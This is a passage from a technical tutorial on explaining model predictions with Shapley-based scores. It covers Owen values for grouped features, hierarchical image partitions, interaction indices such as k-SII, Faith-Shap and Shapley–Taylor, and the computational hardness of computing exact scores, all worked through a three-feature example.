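| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 5.75 | 3.75 | 1.5 |

Features 1 and 2 total 9.5, which is the merged score of their group. In general, suppose there are m groups and feature i belongs to group B, which has b members. Let R be a set of other groups, Q the features in those groups, and K a set of i's fellow members. The Owen value is

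$$\omega_i=\sum_{R}\;\sum_{K\subseteq B\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|R|!\,(m-|R|-1)!}{m!}\cdot\frac{|K|!\,(b-|K|-1)!}{b!}\Big[v(Q\cup K\cup\{i\})-v(Q\cup K)\Big]$$

The first fraction is the Shapley weight between groups, and the second is the Shapley weight within the group. Other groups are either wholly present or absent, while i's own group can be partly present. *What Moved the Alarm Score?* (2026) uses groups of two, so the within-group step averages what a member adds before its partner and what it adds after. Adding the two partners' formulas cancels every term in which only one of them is present, leaving the group's merged score.

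The Möbius coefficients also give a shortcut to the Owen value. Each coefficient goes in equal parts to the groups that have members in its set, and each group divides its part equally among those members. The coefficient for the set of all three features is 3. Feature 3 gets half of it because it is alone in its group, while features 1 and 2 share a group and get a quarter each. Feature 3 therefore gets twice as much as either of the others, although all three are equally necessary for this amount. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) note in *Dimensions of Power*, a survey of such scores, that the Owen value breaks Shapley's symmetry axiom, because two features with identical effects can score differently if they belong to different groups.

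### What grouping saves

A hundred features have 2¹⁰⁰ coalitions, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Putting them into 10 groups and treating each group as one player reduces this to 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and evaluating the model on these gives exact group scores. All the features have to be grouped, since merging one set of ten and leaving the other 90 features separate still leaves 2⁹¹ coalitions. Owen values for all 100 features require more model evaluations than group scores, because we also have to evaluate coalitions that include only some of the features in one group. With ten features per group, that takes about 5.2 million coalitions.

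Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, measured how much grouping reduced the computation needed to explain forecasts of electricity demand. Their model receives 2,184 numbers, mostly hourly readings and calendar entries. A standard sampling explainer that treated each number as a player needed 4,368,000 model calls and 484 seconds per explanation. They then divided the numbers into 13 groups, one for each of the past seven days of demand and one for each other variable, such as temperature. With the same number of sampled orders, the explainer needed 26,000 calls and 3.5 seconds.

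Thirteen groups have only 8,192 coalitions, so Hertel and colleagues could evaluate all of them. They had trained their model to forecast with any of the groups missing, so they did not need to sample replacement values. An explanation took 0.6 seconds and was exact for that model's own way of leaving features out.

### Choosing the groups

Hertel and colleagues grouped the inputs by meaning. This also makes removal more realistic, because one can replace a whole day of demand with another real day, while replacing single hours independently produces jumps that never occur. They then used the Owen value to put the seven days into one larger group. The formula thus scored past demand as a single variable alongside temperature before dividing its credit among the days.

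In a fraud-detection example, Naudot and colleagues group a location mismatch, a foreign IP address and VPN use because all three describe the circumstances of a login. The merged score measures the login evidence as a whole, and the Owen value also shows which signal contributed most. They advise grouping features only if people would naturally interpret or remove them together.

Grouping by correlation is easier to automate, and if it makes the groups independent of one another, marginal and conditional removal give the same scores. But a merged score would not show that a model uses only one of two correlated features.

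There is little experimental evidence either way. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026) report in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* that, on census data, the correlations between their Owen scores were closer to the correlations between the features than the correlations between ordinary SHAP scores were. This is weak support, because accurate scores for a model need not reproduce the correlations in its data.

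### Dividing up an image

An image has too many pixels to score individually and no column names to group them by. The image explainer in the SHAP software library cuts the picture into rectangles, halving each along its longer side. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Owen formula but replaces the rectangles. Its method starts from single pixels and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the lowest combined score for colour range, area and perimeter, until one region covers the image. The merges form a tree in which each region larger than a pixel has two parts. The method then works down from the top, splitting the region with the highest score at each step. Each split takes two model evaluations. When the evaluation budget runs out, the pixels in each unsplit region share its score equally.

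They compared the colour-based tree with the rectangles in seven experiments with 274 to 621 images each, covering image classifiers, an object detector, a facial-attribute model and an anomaly detector. Two measures tracked the model's output as the highest-scoring pixels were added or removed, and two measured how well those pixels overlapped with the outline of the object. The colour-based tree had better average results on all four measures, but on a standard ResNet50 classifier the rectangles were slightly better when pixels were added.

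In one of the seven experiments, Rashid and colleagues replaced the neural network with a function that returns the fraction of the object's pixels still present. This game is additive, so every hierarchy gives the same exact scores when followed down to single pixels. The colour-based tree still did better at budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 evaluations, so its advantage must come from reaching the object's outline in fewer splits. For a real network, the exact Owen values also differ between the two trees, and the other experiments cannot separate that difference from the gain in speed.

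The merging rule used to build the tree also affects the results. On 100 images with a budget of 100 evaluations, leaving colour out of the rule cut the best overlap with the object by 24.4%, while leaving out the perimeter cut it by 3.8%. Twenty graduate students ranked four kinds of explanation for four images, putting the colour-based tree first in 51% of the rankings and the rectangles first in 6%. However, the students were judging helpfulness and could not know which regions the classifier had used.

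O-Shap, the method of Zhou and colleagues, uses the model's outputs to help draw the regions. An edge detector makes the initial segments, and the method then merges neighbouring segments if the model gives similar outputs for each one alone. This is meant to keep the levels consistent, so that if the model detects a dog in a small segment, it also detects one in the larger segment that contains it.

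On ImageNet images with outlined objects, O-Shap had an average overlap of 0.338 with the outline, against 0.278 for ordinary SHAP and 0.225 for h-SHAP, an earlier hierarchical method. It agreed less than either with a bounding box around the object, scoring 0.471 against 0.615 for SHAP and 0.494 for h-SHAP. It took 2.5 seconds per image on a ResNet50, compared with 3.7 for SHAP and 0.5 for h-SHAP. Zhou and colleagues compared their segments with rectangles and standard colour segments only by showing heatmaps, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the improvement is due to the partition.

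The merging rule also has a problem, because two segments with similar outputs do not necessarily work together. In the running example, features 2 and 3 are each worth 0 alone, so the rule would merge them first, even though the largest joint effect is between features 1 and 2. The proof of consistency assumes that a merged segment scores the average of its parts, which may not hold for a model with interactions. In the four-player game, for example, A and B each score 0 separately but score 1 together.

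Another weakness of all the overlap measures is that they score an explanation higher for tracing the object, even if the classifier relied on one part of it or on the background.

### Signs that the grouping misleads

The easiest warning to check for is a score that moves when someone redraws the groups. Here are the Owen values of the running example under every partition into two groups:

| Groups | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
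| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No grouping (Shapley) | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| {1,2} and {3} | 5.75 | 3.75 | 1.5 |
| {1,3} and {2} | 5.75 | 4.5 | 0.75 |
| {2,3} and {1} | 6.5 | 3.75 | 0.75 |

The ranking stays the same, but feature 3's score doubles from 0.75 to 1.5 even though the model and the input have not changed. Rankings can also change, as they did when Naudot and colleagues applied the Shapley and Owen values to a small model that predicts disease from symptoms. They advise against comparing scores across partitions because each partition defines its own game. Computing the scores under two or three partitions that a domain expert would accept is still useful. If a conclusion holds under only one of them, it depends on the grouping at least as much as on the model.

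A group total can also be small because its members have opposite effects. Suppose a group has two features, one that adds 1 to every coalition and one that subtracts 1. Their sum, merged score and Union score are all 0, as they would be for two features that the model ignores. Zhou and colleagues list an axiom under which every member of a group scores zero if the group as a whole never changes the output, and they present the Owen value as satisfying it. The Owen value violates the axiom in this example, because it gives the two features 1 and −1. Users can therefore find the hidden effects by comparing the members' Owen values with the group total.

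## Scoring what features contribute only in combination

In the running example, the merged score of features 1 and 2 is 9.5, but feature 1 produces 2 of those points alone. An interaction score leaves out such individual contributions. It is the natural choice for studying the combination itself, and Sarpong and Commey give drug combinations and protein–protein interactions as examples. The several interaction scores in use all start from the same quantity and differ mostly in how they average it.

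### The discrete derivative

Take two features i and j, and let T be a set of other features that are already present. The discrete derivative of the pair at T is

$$\Delta_{ij}(T)=v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})+v(T)$$

The interaction between features i and j is the output with both present, minus the output with each one alone, plus the output with neither. This equals the effect of adding both features, minus the effect of adding only i, minus the effect of adding only j. It is zero if the two separate effects add up to the effect of adding both.

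For features 1 and 2, this gives 8 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 6 without feature 3 and 11 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 9 with it. So the pair has two derivatives, and feature 3 strengthens the interaction by 3.

The definition extends to any set S by alternating the signs:

$$\Delta_S(T)=\sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}\,v(T\cup L)$$

For three features, this is the change in a pair's derivative when the third feature is added, which is 9 − 6 = 3 in the example. If T is empty, the formula gives the Möbius coefficient m(S). A set has one Möbius coefficient but a separate derivative for every coalition of the other features, so a single score has to combine these derivatives.

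### Two averages: the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices

Grabisch and Roubens's Shapley interaction index (SII), from 1999, is the average

$$I^{\text{SII}}_S=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-|S|)!}{(n-|S|+1)!}\,\Delta_S(T)$$

The weights come from a random order, as they do for the Shapley value. We fuse S into one player, shuffle the players, and average the derivative at the set of features that come before the fused player. The pair {1,2} has a derivative of 6 without feature 3 and 9 with it, and each case occurs half the time, so the pair scores (6 + 9)/2 = 7.5. The pairs {1,3} and {2,3} have a derivative of 0 without the remaining feature and 3 with it, so each scores 1.5.

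The Banzhaf interaction index gives every coalition of the other features the same weight:

$$I^{\text{Bzf}}_S=\frac{1}{2^{\,n-|S|}}\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\Delta_S(T)$$

With three features, each pair has only one feature outside it, so the two indices agree on all pairs. They differ in larger games. For example, if an amount appears only when four features are all present, each of their six pairs gets 1/3 of it under SII and 1/4 under the Banzhaf index.

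Both indices satisfy versions of the Shapley axioms for sets: linearity, symmetry, and a dummy axiom under which a feature that always adds the same amount interacts with nothing. These don't determine a unique score, so Grabisch and Roubens added a recursive axiom that ties each pair's score to scores for single features. In *KernelSHAP-IQ*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) write this axiom in terms of the merged score: the SII of a pair is the Shapley value of the merged pair, minus the Shapley value of each member in a game without the other. For features 1 and 2 that is 9.5 − 2 − 0 = 7.5. Kępczyński and Skibski also connect the two scores, by showing that SII is the synergy counterpart of the merged score.

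Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020), in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*, argue for the Banzhaf index with a different list of axioms. These include symmetry and monotonicity, which requires a set's score to be larger in one game than in another if its derivatives are all at least as large and at least one is larger. A limit condition sets the full set's score equal to its Möbius coefficient. The most distinctive axiom, generalized 2-efficiency, requires that if we merge two features into one, the merged feature's interaction with any other set equals the sum of the two original interactions.

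The motivating case is a text parser that may or may not split "isn't" into "is" and "n't". In the running example, splitting feature 2 into two tokens raised its total Shapley score. Under the Banzhaf value, feature 2 scores 3.75 as a word and its two tokens score 1.875 each, so the total does not change. Its interaction with feature 1 is 7.5 before the split. After the split, each token's interaction with feature 1 is 3.75, whereas SII would give 4 for each.

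Neither index divides up the prediction. The single-feature SII scores are the Shapley values, which already total 11, and adding the pairs brings the sum to 21.5. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) gives a more extreme example, a majority function that outputs 1 if at least half the features are present and 0 otherwise. As the number of features grows, the sum of SII over all sets grows in magnitude without limit and keeps switching sign, although the output never exceeds 1.

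### Three scores that add up

To get scores that sum to v(N), one chooses a maximum order k and scores every set of up to k features. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) points out that linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency determine a unique answer when k = 1, but not for any higher order, so each of the three main proposals adds its own requirement.

**k-SII**, also called n-Shapley values, keeps SII for the sets of size k and corrects the smaller sets for double counting. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, define it recursively, starting from the Shapley values and adding one order at a time. Written out, the definition is

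$$\Phi^{k}_S=\sum_{R\supseteq S,\;|R|\le k}B_{|R|-|S|}\;I^{\text{SII}}_R$$

where the B's are the Bernoulli numbers, a standard sequence that begins 1, −1/2, 1/6, 0. They are the only weights that make the scores add up to the prediction. At order 2, a feature keeps its Shapley value minus half of every pair score it takes part in. Feature 1 gets 6 − (7.5 + 1.5)/2 = 1.5, feature 2 gets 4 − 4.5 = −0.5, and feature 3 gets 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. At order n, the scores are the Möbius coefficients. The attraction of k-SII is that it runs in steps from the Shapley values to a complete description of v, using one fixed set of SII scores throughout.

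**The Shapley–Taylor index** treats sets below the maximum order differently from sets at the maximum order:

$$I^{\text{ST}}_S=\begin{cases}\Delta_S(\emptyset) & |S|<k\\[4pt] \dfrac{k}{n}\displaystyle\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\frac{\Delta_S(T)}{\binom{n-1}{|T|}} & |S|=k\end{cases}$$

At order 2, a single feature's score is its effect when added to the empty input, so the three features score 2, 0 and 0. For a pair, we take the derivative at the set of features that precede both members, and average it over all orders of the features. Feature 3 precedes both features 1 and 2 in a third of the orders, so their score is (2/3) × 6 + (1/3) × 9 = 7. The other two pairs score 1 each.

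The Shapley-Taylor index must also satisfy the interaction distribution axiom. If an amount appears only when a certain set of features is complete, no smaller subset with fewer than k features may receive any of it. The index is named by analogy with the Taylor series. Suppose each feature is present independently with probability x. The expected value of the running example is then 2x + 6x² + 3x³. The order-2 index keeps the first-order coefficient, 2, and divides the remaining 6 + 3 = 9 among the pairs.

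**Faith-Shap** starts from another property of Shapley values, which is that they are the best additive approximation of v under a certain weighting of the coalitions. Tsai and colleagues ask for the best approximation that includes interactions up to order k. The scores E minimise

$$\sum_{\emptyset\ne S\subsetneq N}\mu(S)\Big[v(S)-\sum_{T\subseteq S,\;1\le|T|\le k}E_T\Big]^2,\qquad \mu(S)\propto\frac{1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

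with the constraint that all the scores sum to v(N). The weights are largest for nearly empty and nearly full coalitions. Among all scores that come from a fit of this kind, Tsai and colleagues prove that only this one satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency together. In terms of the Möbius coefficients, with s and t for the sizes of S and T, the solution is

$$E_S=m(S)+\sum_{T\supsetneq S,\;|T|>k}\lambda_{s,t}\,m(T),\qquad \lambda_{s,t}=(-1)^{k-s}\,\frac{s\,\binom{k}{s}\,\binom{t-1}{k}}{(k+s)\,\binom{t+k-1}{k+s}}$$

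At order 2, a three-way coefficient therefore adds 1/2 of its value to the score of each of its pairs and −1/6 of its value to the score of each of its features. That coefficient is 3 in the running example, so feature 1 scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the pair {1,2} scores 6 + 1.5 = 7.5, exactly as under k-SII.

| Score at order 2 | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
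| SII | 6 | 4 | 1 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 21.5 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 5.75 | 3.75 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 20.75 |
| k-SII | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 11 |
| Faith-Shap | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 11 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 2 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 11 |

Splitting each pair score in the last three rows equally between its two features makes each feature's total equal its Shapley value. For feature 2, the total is −0.5 + 3.75 + 0.75 = 4 under k-SII and 0 + 3.5 + 0.5 = 4 under Shapley–Taylor. This holds in every game because the totals satisfy all four Shapley axioms, and only the Shapley values do. The three methods therefore always give a feature the same total but differ in how much of it they assign to the feature alone.

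### Why a helpful feature can score below zero

Feature 2 never lowers the output of the running example, yet two of the methods give it −0.5. The reason is that an order-2 explanation has no place for the 3 points that need all three features, and the methods have to put them somewhere. We can see what each one does by adding up the scores inside every coalition and comparing the sum with v:

| Coalition | v(S) | Sum under k-SII or Faith-Shap | Sum under Shapley–Taylor |
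| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {1} | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| {2} | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| {3} | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| {1,2} | 8 | 8.5 | 9 |
| {1,3} | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| {2,3} | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| {1,2,3} | 11 | 11 | 11 |

k-SII and Faith-Shap are off by half a point on every coalition except the full one. Shapley–Taylor is exact for single features and off by a whole point for pairs. The −0.5 is therefore a correction for pair scores that are slightly too high. It is not an estimate of what feature 2 does to the output, and anyone who reads it as "this feature lowers the prediction" has misread it.

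Dhamdhere and colleagues consider this a defect. Their example is a model that adds 1 for each of three features, plus an amount c when all three are present. Shapley–Taylor gives each feature the expected score of 1 and each pair c/3. SII gives each pair c/2, so the interactions total 1.5c rather than c, and the single-feature scores must shrink to compensate. They print the reduced score as 1 − c/3, but their definition gives 1 + c/3 − c/2 = 1 − c/6, which is negative when c exceeds 6.

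That is a good reason not to show k-SII or Faith-Shap scores for single features to someone who will take them at face value, but a weaker reason to prefer Shapley–Taylor overall, because being exact on single features makes its errors on pairs larger.

### Where k-SII and Faith-Shap part

k-SII and Faith-Shap agree in the running example only because it has three features. With a fourth feature they can differ, and the presence probability x from the Taylor argument shows why.

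Suppose four features contribute 1 when all are present and nothing otherwise. For any pair of them, the derivative is 1 if the other two are present and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is x² when each feature is present independently with probability x. Tsai and colleagues collect results showing that, for sets of the maximum order, every score in this section is a weighted average of such expected derivatives over x. SII, and therefore k-SII, weights all values of x from 0 to 1 equally, while the Banzhaf index uses only x = 1/2. Shapley–Taylor gives more weight to small x, where coalitions are nearly empty, and Faith-Shap concentrates its weight around x = 1/2.

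| Order-2 score for a four-way term of 1 | Each feature | Each pair | Average squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k-SII | −1/4 | 1/3 | 0.053 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/5 | 3/10 | 0.050 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 1/6 | 0.098 |

The last column measures the error in reproducing v from the scores in the game of just these four features, using Faith-Shap's own weights. Faith-Shap necessarily has the lowest error by that measure, but its margin over k-SII is tiny. In the running example, the two methods agreed because a pair's expected derivative contains x but not x², and the average of x is 1/2 under both.

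### Reading the signs

A positive interaction usually means synergy and a negative one redundancy, but only when the features raise the output, which is another reason to read interactions alongside the single scores. Suppose two features each lower the output by 3, and together lower it by 4. They overlap, yet their interaction is −4 + 3 + 3 = +2. In a random forest that predicts Boston house prices, Dhamdhere and colleagues found that where the predicted price was below average, the single scores were negative and the pair scores were mostly positive, probably because the features were correlated and partly repeated each other.

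Text models produce a third case, in which combining words reverses their meaning. Tsai and colleagues explained a BERT language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. In one review, "Never" and "forgot" each had a negative score, but the pair scored +0.818. In another, "only" and "good" each had a positive score, but the pair scored −0.375, since "the only good element" is faint praise. Labeling the first pair synergistic and the second redundant would not capture this reversal.

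A zero is even harder to interpret, because it can be an average of opposite effects. For example, the majority function with three features outputs 1 when any two are present. For each pair, the derivative is +1 when the third feature is absent, since neither member is sufficient alone. When the third feature is present, the derivative is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, since either member is then enough. SII averages these to 0, and at order 2 both k-SII and Faith-Shap give each feature 1/3 and each pair 0. Shapley–Taylor gives each feature 0 and each pair 1/3. Dhamdhere and colleagues prefer the second answer, because they see a majority vote as entirely a matter of interaction. But neither pair score shows that the pair changes from synergy to redundancy when the third feature is added. Only the two derivatives, or the three-way score of −2, show this change.

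### Latitude and longitude in California

Giving latitude and longitude a score as a pair left latitude with almost no credit of its own for the $454,000 house near San Francisco, which Fumagalli and colleagues place at longitude −122.44 and latitude 37.8. This makes sense because the line at 37.8 degrees runs from San Francisco across the farmland of the Central Valley and into the mountains, so latitude is of little use for guessing the price unless the longitude is also known to be on the coast. Longitude keeps a high score of its own because it separates the coast from the interior. The shapiq tutorial gives $210,000 for an otherwise similar house that is also near the ocean but far from any major centre.

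The role of location can differ between models, and between houses in the same model. shapiq's *SHAP-IQ with scikit-learn* explains a random forest's prediction for a different house. Latitude has a Shapley value of +$14,800 and longitude −$25,600, while the SII of the pair is only −$4,400. Subtracting half of each feature's pair scores from its Shapley value gives its order-2 k-SII score, which is about +$25,600 for latitude and −$18,700 for longitude. Latitude's own score is larger here when pairs are scored separately. The strongest interaction for this house is between the age of the houses in the district and the number of people per household, at +$10,400.

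An additive model's predictions also don't determine how much of an effect belongs to a pair of features. If a model has a term for latitude, a term for longitude and a joint term, any function of latitude can be moved from the joint term to the latitude term without changing a prediction. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) shows that an arbitrary split can be misleading. In one model of the same housing data, the raw joint term placed the most expensive real estate in the Pacific Ocean because of the influence of the Los Angeles and San Francisco areas. "Purification", which moves everything that one coordinate can explain alone into that coordinate's own term, removed the problem.

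Shapley-based scores also depend on this choice, although less visibly. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that every way of splitting a model into single and joint terms corresponds to exactly one value function. The rule for removing features defines the value function, so choosing that rule also determines the split.

### Why no score has won

When the model has no interactions above order k, the three efficient scores all equal the Möbius coefficients. Bordt and von Luxburg prove this for marginal removal, and for conditional removal if the features are independent. The scores therefore differ only in how they treat interactions too large for the explanation to list, and no fact about the model settles which treatment is right.

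Tsai and colleagues try to settle by intuition how individuals and pairs should be scored. In their example, 11 people work on a task that needs at least two. Each person contributes 1, and each pair loses 0.1 on average because the two may fail to cooperate. Tsai and colleagues argue that a person should score about 1 and a pair about −0.1.

| Score at order 2 | Each person | Each pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
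| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 |
| k-SII | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 0.1 |

The sign of the pair score depends on the method. Because one person alone produces nothing, a pair's derivative is +1.9 when nobody else is there, −1.1 with one other person and −0.1 with any larger group. Shapley–Taylor gives the most weight to small groups, so its score is positive, while Faith-Shap mostly reflects the larger groups, so its score is negative.

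I think the example justifies Faith-Shap only for a reader who wants to predict the output of typical coalitions.

Someone who asks what one person achieves alone should get 0, which is the Shapley–Taylor answer.

Another objection, from Patel and colleagues, is that Shapley–Taylor violates monotonicity below the maximum order. If a model outputs c when three features are all present and 0 otherwise, Shapley–Taylor gives the pair {1,2} a score of c/3 when the maximum order is 2 but 0 when it is 3, however large c is. At order 3, though, the triple has its own score of c, and k-SII and Faith-Shap also give the pair 0.

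The case for Faith-Shap as the best approximation has also weakened. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that pairwise SII also solves a least-squares problem, with different weights and with the Shapley values already fitted. For higher orders they only conjecture this, though it held in their numerical checks. They also object that Faith-Shap has to be solved again for each k, whereas the SII scores used to compute k-SII stay the same.

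Researchers are still proposing new scores. Kępczyński and Skibski's Intersection Shapley value is the synergy counterpart of their Union value. For a pair, it equals the sum of the two features' Shapley values minus the pair's Union score. For features 1 and 2 that is 10 − 6 = 4, far below the 7 or 7.5 of the older scores.

### Choosing a score and an order

Shapley–Taylor suits readers who will look at the single-feature scores first, because each is easy to understand as the change when that feature joins the empty input. The scores therefore depend closely on the baseline and are a poor choice if the empty input is unrealistic. Faith-Shap is better when the scores must predict the model's output with features missing, and regression can estimate it directly. k-SII fits work that already uses Shapley values. It is also practical for tree models, where *Beyond TreeSHAP* (2024) uses the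 structure of the trees to compute SII of any order without going through every coalition. The Banzhaf index makes most sense when the division into features is arbitrary, as with tokens, and the scores don't need to sum to the prediction.

If exact values are available, calculating both k-SII and Shapley–Taylor at the same order takes almost no computing time. Under marginal removal, any difference between them means that the model has interactions above that order. If a conclusion depends on which score is used, it should be postponed until a higher-order explanation is available.

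Higher orders soon become unwieldy. With 20 features there are 210 scores at order 2 and 1,350 at order 3. shapiq's *Getting Started* lists the ten largest of the 162 k-SII scores for a California house at order 4. Two belong to single features, five to pairs and three to triples. The three pairs formed from income, house age and household size each have a score between $37,500 and $48,500, while the triple has a score of −$36,300. The reader needs all four scores to understand any one of them.

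Estimation also sets a limit, because v is usually an average over sampled replacement values. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with checkerboard functions, which consist of a single interaction of known order, using between 100 and 1,000,000 samples. They could measure a three-way interaction precisely and reliably detect a seven-way one, but measuring the seven-way interaction precisely would have taken too many samples. With too few samples, false lower-order effects appeared, which is a particular problem because people look at those effects first.

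Order 2 is therefore a sensible default, and order 3 is worth computing when there is a specific triple of features to examine. Above order 3, the scores are more useful for showing how much a model relies on complex interactions than for explaining a prediction. Bordt and von Luxburg draw them as stacked bars, dividing each interaction equally among its features so that each feature's bars sum to its Shapley value. Their plots show very high-order interactions in a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar training examples. Listing those examples would explain its predictions better than any set of interaction scores.

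## Deciding whether an exact answer is affordable

The running example has only eight coalitions, so we could write down the whole table of v and compute every score exactly. With n features there are 2ⁿ coalitions. Whether computing exact scores is still practical depends on n, how long one evaluation takes, and what we know about the model's structure.

### Coalitions to evaluate, scores to report

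Suppose one evaluation of v takes 10 milliseconds.

| Features | Coalitions | Time to evaluate all | Pairs | Sets of five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 seconds | 45 | 252 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2.9 hours | 190 | 15,504 |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 124 days | 435 | 142,506 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10²⁰ years | 4,950 | 75,287,520 |

The number of coalitions determines how often we have to run the model. The last two columns give the number of scores we could report, which is n choose k for sets of size k.

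Once we have stored v for every coalition, we can calculate all the scores in the earlier sections without running the model again. With 20 features, converting the stored values into Möbius coefficients takes about ten million subtractions, which a computer can do in less than a second. But calculating fewer scores doesn't reduce the number of coalitions we need to evaluate. With 100 features, the Shapley interaction index (SII) of a single pair is an average over 2⁹⁸ discrete derivatives.

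More hardware helps, but each added feature doubles the work. At ten milliseconds per coalition, a thousand machines could evaluate every coalition of 30 features in three hours, but 40 features would take 1,024 times as long. A coalition can also take longer than ten milliseconds, since marginal removal with 50 background rows requires 50 model runs per coalition. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, needed exact scores as a reference for testing estimators on 54 datasets. They evaluated every coalition only for games with up to 25 features, where a single prediction can require 33.6 million coalitions.

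### Why a black box has no exact shortcut

Suppose we can't look inside the model and can only choose coalitions and observe v. In the running example, imagine we have evaluated every coalition except {1,3}. Its value is 2, but the other seven values would be the same if it were 5. The Shapley values would then be 6.5, 3 and 1.5 instead of 6, 4 and 1, and the SII of features 1 and 2 would be 6 instead of 7.5.

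The same thing happens in every game, because the Shapley formula gives every coalition a non-zero weight. If v(S) rises by δ, the score of each feature in S rises by

$$\delta\,\frac{(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!}$$

and the score of each feature outside S falls by

$$\delta\,\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}.$$

An algorithm that skips S returns the same answer for both games, so it must be wrong for at least one of them. The argument also applies to the Banzhaf value, which weights all coalitions equally.

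Some Shapley–Taylor scores can be computed exactly without evaluating every coalition. Each score below the maximum order is a Möbius coefficient, so it depends only on coalitions inside its own set. If the maximum order is 3, the exact scores of all single features and pairs among 100 features take 5,051 evaluations, or less than a minute at 10 milliseconds each. The scores of the triples depend on all 2¹⁰⁰ coalitions.

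A good approximation can still be possible with fewer evaluations. With 20 features, a coalition of ten has a weight of about one in 1.8 million in each member's score, so skipping it barely changes those scores unless v is extreme there. But an exact answer from fewer evaluations requires some knowledge of v beyond the observed values.

### When knowing the model doesn't help

The model's weights or splits give us such knowledge, but it isn't always enough. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the time grows like n² or n³, say, rather than 2ⁿ. The class NP contains yes-or-no problems whose proposed solutions are easy to check, such as whether any input satisfies a logical formula. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the corresponding counting problems, such as how many inputs satisfy the formula. A problem is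 #P-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in #P. Such an algorithm would also give one for every problem in NP, because if we can count the solutions, we know whether there are any.

Shapley scores involve counting because they are measured from the model's average output. Suppose each of n features is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model outputs 1 when the input satisfies some formula. Its average output is then the number of satisfying inputs divided by 2ⁿ. By efficiency, the scores add up to the prediction minus this average, so anyone who has the prediction and all the scores can work out the count.

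The reverse also holds when the features are independent. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, prove that for any model, computing the scores is then exactly as hard as computing the model's average output. Several of the fast algorithms below use the same trick as their proof.

If each feature is set to its explained value with probability x and otherwise left random, the average output is a polynomial in x. For the running example, it is 2x + 6x² + 3x³. Substituting x = z/(1 + z) and multiplying by (1 + z)³ gives 2z + 10z² + 11z³. The coefficients of z, z² and z³ are the total values of the coalitions with one, two and three features, respectively. With n features, computing the average output at n + 1 different values of z gives enough linear equations to find these totals.

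To score one feature, we do this once with the feature present and once with it absent. With feature 1 present, the totals are 2, 10 and 11 for coalitions containing zero, one and two of the other features. With it absent, they are all 0. The Shapley weights for these sizes are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, so the score is 2/3 + 10/6 + 11/3 = 6, as before.

The average output is easy to compute for linear regression and decision trees, so their scores are easy too. For the probability from a logistic regression, computing the scores is #P-hard even with independent features. This difficulty depends on the choice of output. The log-odds of the same model are a weighted sum of the features, so a feature's marginal score on that scale is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average.

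With conditional removal, dependence between features can make exact computation hard even for trivial classifiers. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that it is #P-hard for such classifiers when the data follow a naive Bayes model, in which the features are independent once we know a hidden class. Intuitively, each kept feature adds its evidence to the log-odds of the class, so the value function contains a logistic function of a sum, as it does in logistic regression.

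The table combines their results with those of Marzouk and colleagues, who compared the removal schemes:

| Model and output | Fixed baseline | Marginal removal | Conditional removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear regression, decision trees, ensembles that add up their trees | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial for independent features, #P-hard for the empirical distribution of a dataset |
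| Tree ensembles that vote for a class | NP-hard | NP-hard or #P-hard, depending on the distribution | NP-hard or #P-hard, depending on the distribution |
| Logistic regression (probability), sigmoid networks | Hard for networks | #P-hard | #P-hard |
| Recurrent networks with ReLU units | coNP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. It is coNP-hard if the same is true for coNP, the class of problems where a "no" answer is easy to check.

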